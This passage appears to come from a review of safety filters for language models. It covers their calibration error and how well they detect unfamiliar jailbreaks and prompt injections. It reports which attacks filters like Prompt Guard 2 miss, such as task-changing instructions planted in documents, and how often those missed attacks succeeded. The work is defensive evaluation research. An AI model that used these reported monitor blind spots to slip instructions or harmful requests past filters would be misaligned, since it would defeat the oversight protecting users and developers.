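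Contextual calibration needs no labelled examples. It divides each label's probability by the probability that the filter gives that label on a blank input, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose WildGuard gives a blank input a 99.5% chance of being safe and a prompt a 95% chance. Dividing 0.95 by 0.995 gives 0.955 for safe, and dividing 0.05 by 0.005 gives 10 for unsafe. After rescaling, the prompt has a 91% chance of being unsafe.

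Contextual calibration probably helps on jailbreaks because it pushes filters that lean towards "safe" back towards "unsafe". On a benchmark with only harmful prompts, it cut WildGuard's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.044 to 0.002, but on one where 87% of the prompts were safe, it raised the ECE from 0.198 to 0.390. The defensive Aegis filter already leans towards "unsafe", and the correction made it worse on jailbreaks. Contextual calibration therefore doesn't identify unfamiliar prompts.

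Some of the published values are hard to reconcile. On HarmBench's ordinary prompts, Liu and colleagues report an ECE of 0.681 for Llama Guard but a miss rate of only 49.8%. These prompts are all harmful, so the miss rate is also the error rate, and the ECE of a filter that is overconfident throughout cannot exceed its error rate. Both figures could be right only if Llama Guard was almost certain when wrong and no more than about 64% confident when right, so they may come from different settings.

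### Newer filters and unfamiliar formats

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) show in *UniGuard* that a filter can be well calibrated on familiar prompts and still fail badly elsewhere. They tested the smallest version of Qwen3Guard, which has 600 million parameters. Its ECE was between 0.045 and 0.075 on four ordinary prompt benchmarks. They then tested it on logs of AI agents' actions and on cases to judge under a supplied policy. They also trained their own filter, UniGuard, starting from Qwen3Guard.

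| Test | Qwen3Guard | UniGuard without calibration training | UniGuard with temperature scaling instead | UniGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of agents' actions (ATBench) | 0.492 | 0.264 | 0.224 | 0.079 |
| Supplied policies (PolicyGuardBench) | 0.414 | 0.381 | 0.207 | 0.100 |
| Supplied policies (DynaBench) | 0.395 | 0.254 | 0.123 | 0.059 |

UniGuard's calibration training compares the filter's predictions across versions of the same case. Pham and colleagues had a language model rewrite 1,000 cases as conversations and as logs from one or more agents. If the filter is 95% confident about one version but gives the correct label an average probability of 60% on the others, the training treats it as overconfident by 35 percentage points and penalises it.

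This resembles the disagreement methods for network traffic, but UniGuard does not produce a novelty score. The comparison happens during training and requires the correct label, whereas the finished filter receives only one version of each case. The tests changed the format and the policy but did not withhold particular attacks. Pham and colleagues do not claim that UniGuard can handle entirely new kinds of harm. They could not calculate an ECE for GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the companies' interfaces did not supply token probabilities.

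Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, change how the filter arrives at its probability. Their LLaDA-Guard estimates how likely the text would be if it were unsafe and how likely it would be if it were safe, then compares the two:

s = log P(text | unsafe) − log P(text | safe), and P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

On seven benchmarks kept out of training, LLaDA-Guard had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.088, compared with 0.138 for Qwen3Guard. Lek and colleagues argue that ordinary filters become overconfident because they only have to predict one label, often possible from a few telling words, while LLaDA-Guard has to account for the whole text.

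Like softmax, the formula discards how well the text fits either label. Log-likelihoods of −200 and −205 give a P(unsafe) of 0.993, and so do −2,000 and −2,005. The formula also assumes that half of all texts are unsafe. If only one in 100 were, the same s of 5 would give a probability of about 0.60.

Filters that reason before answering can also give scores so extreme that there is hardly any room to adjust the threshold. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), 99.8% of a reasoning filter's scores were almost exactly zero or one. When the test allowed false alarms on only 1% of harmless inputs, the filter kept about a tenth of its recall. A filter for text and images that returned only a label had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.043, which temperature scaling reduced to 0.015.

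### Low calibration error on a test full of missed attacks

Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, examined three released prompt-injection filters and a general language model that he asked to judge whether an input contained an injection. He set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless direct prompts, then kept it fixed for other kinds of input. These are the shares of attacks missed:

| Attack | ProtectAI v2 | Prompt Guard 2, large | Prompt Guard 2, small | General model as judge |
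|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection in a direct prompt | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% | 31.2% |
| Jailbreak | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% | 8.1% |
| Scam or misinformation placed in a document | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% | 46.7% |
| Instruction in a document that changes the model's task | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% | 80.5% |

The released filters already missed more than half of the direct injections, so unfamiliar input was not their only problem. They did worst on instructions that change the model's task but contain nothing harmful. Biswas's further tests suggest that these filters respond mainly to suspicious wording and do not detect when a document contains instructions.

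The large Prompt Guard 2 had an ECE of only 0.062 on scams and misinformation in documents. That test had 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents, so a filter that gave every input an attack probability of zero would have scored 0.072. On the attacks alone, the average gap between the predicted probability and the true label was 0.907.

Biswas calls this gap severe miscalibration, but even a perfectly calibrated filter can have a large gap on attacks alone. The gap does show that Prompt Guard 2 gave attacks an average probability of 9.3%. It still caught 78% of them because it flagged anything above 0.4%. With a threshold of 50%, it could have caught at most 19%.

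Biswas also reports that the filters gave the attacks they missed an average probability of at least 99% of being harmless. He acknowledges that this result is partly due to the test's design, because a missed attack must score below the filter's threshold, and the released filters had thresholds between 0.4% and 2.8%.

The general model failed on task-changing instructions because its threshold was too high for this kind of input and flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents. Its AUROC was 0.909, so it ranked most attacks above harmless documents, and a lower threshold would catch more attacks. The released filters, by contrast, had AUROCs of only 0.42 to 0.63, so no threshold could separate attacks from harmless documents well.

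The missed attacks were often effective. Biswas ran the document attacks against two open language models, which followed the planted instructions 41% and 43% of the time. The attacks that the two larger filters missed worked about as often as those they caught.

### Withholding datasets and attack families

The following tests measure detection, not calibration. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), of the security company Zenity, trained simple classifiers on the internal values a language model computes for each prompt. Fomin gathered about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, merged two datasets that were very similar, and then withheld one dataset at a time from training. The ordinary test instead split prompts from every dataset between training and test data.

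| Language model supplying the values | AUROC, ordinary test | AUROC, dataset withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

This is probably because the classifiers learned to recognise datasets. Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five only harmless prompts, so recognising the source is often enough to give the right label. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset from the same internal values 89% of the time. Seven standard remedies changed accuracy on withheld datasets by −1.75 to +0.7 percentage points.

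Part of the drop may come from pooling scores that are not comparable. Fomin trains a separate classifier for each withheld dataset, then pools all the scores to calculate AUROC. If one classifier's scores run higher than another's, the pooled AUROC falls even if each classifier ranks its own prompts well. Fomin notes that the best threshold varies widely between withheld datasets, which would fit this explanation. But accuracy at a fixed threshold also fell without related training data, from 94.5% to 69.1% on one dataset, though only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another.

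Averages can hide complete failures here too. When one attack dataset was withheld, the classifier caught 98.9% of that dataset's attacks using values from Llama, but none using values from the smaller Qwen model.

Unseen attacks are much easier to detect when they closely resemble the attacks used in training. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) withheld each of four attack families from training in turn and caught an average of 99.98% of the unseen attacks, with no false alarms. The attacks in all four families are designed to make a model reveal the developer's hidden instructions, so the three families left in training probably had much in common with the fourth.

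*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tested its filter on new wordings of one type of prompt injection, which takes effect only when a certain condition is met. The filter caught 88.0% of these attacks inside ordinary documents and wrongly flagged 4.7% of harmless documents. If one document in 1,000 contained such an attack, only about 2% of the flagged documents would contain one. Without the surrounding documents, the AUROC was 0.9999, but according to the paper, a score that high could come from a shortcut.

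Regular retraining alone does not solve the problem. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) tested two detectors on 2,800 automatically generated jailbreaks of a kind neither had seen before. A monitor that tries to isolate the adversarial part of a prompt found about four times as many as a regularly retrained classifier.

### Similarity to known jailbreaks

Similarity scores work for prompts much as they do for network flows. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) averages a prompt's activations in one layer of the filter and measures the Mahalanobis distance from that average to the centres of the safe and unsafe training prompts. It flags the prompt as unfamiliar if the smaller of the two distances exceeds a threshold, so a new jailbreak that resembles safe prompts still counts as familiar. Fomin used Mahalanobis distance to classify prompts directly, and this method was 5.8 percentage points less accurate than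 the trained classifier on withheld datasets.

Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, look for new attack methods in a stream of attack prompts:

1. Measure each prompt's Mahalanobis distance from every known attack method, using the internal values of the language model under attack.
2. Turn each distance into a conformal p-value by comparing it with held-out prompts from that method.
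3. For each known method, average −ln p over the last ten prompts. The average is about 1 if the prompts come from that method and higher if they don't fit it.
4. Take the lowest of these averages, and raise an alarm if it stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row.

Suppose there are two known methods and the threshold is 2. Averages of 3.0 and 1.1 raise no alarm because the second method explains the prompts. If the averages are 3.0 and 2.6, neither method explains the prompts, and three such results in a row raise an alarm.

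Qian and colleagues withheld each of eleven attack methods in turn. Their detector flagged the new method in 45.8% of streams, and a version that accumulates evidence over the whole stream flagged it in 64.8%. Neither raised a false alarm on 1,835 streams that each contained one known method. But each stream with a new method contained 500 prompts from it, so these results provide little evidence about catching a single new jailbreak. The approach also assumes that the stream contains only attacks, so something else must first separate them from ordinary requests.

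New attack methods that resembled a known one were the hardest to detect. The correlation between detection and distance from the nearest known method was 0.98, but a high correlation is partly to be expected because Qian and colleagues calculated the distance from the same p-values that the detector uses.

They also replayed recorded attacks to see what the alarms would add to an existing filter. Prompt Guard 2 alone stopped 30.4% of the attacks that had originally succeeded. Adding the ten-prompt detector raised this to 37.4%, and the cumulative version raised it to 40.0%, assuming that a stricter review after each alarm would have stopped every harmful reply.
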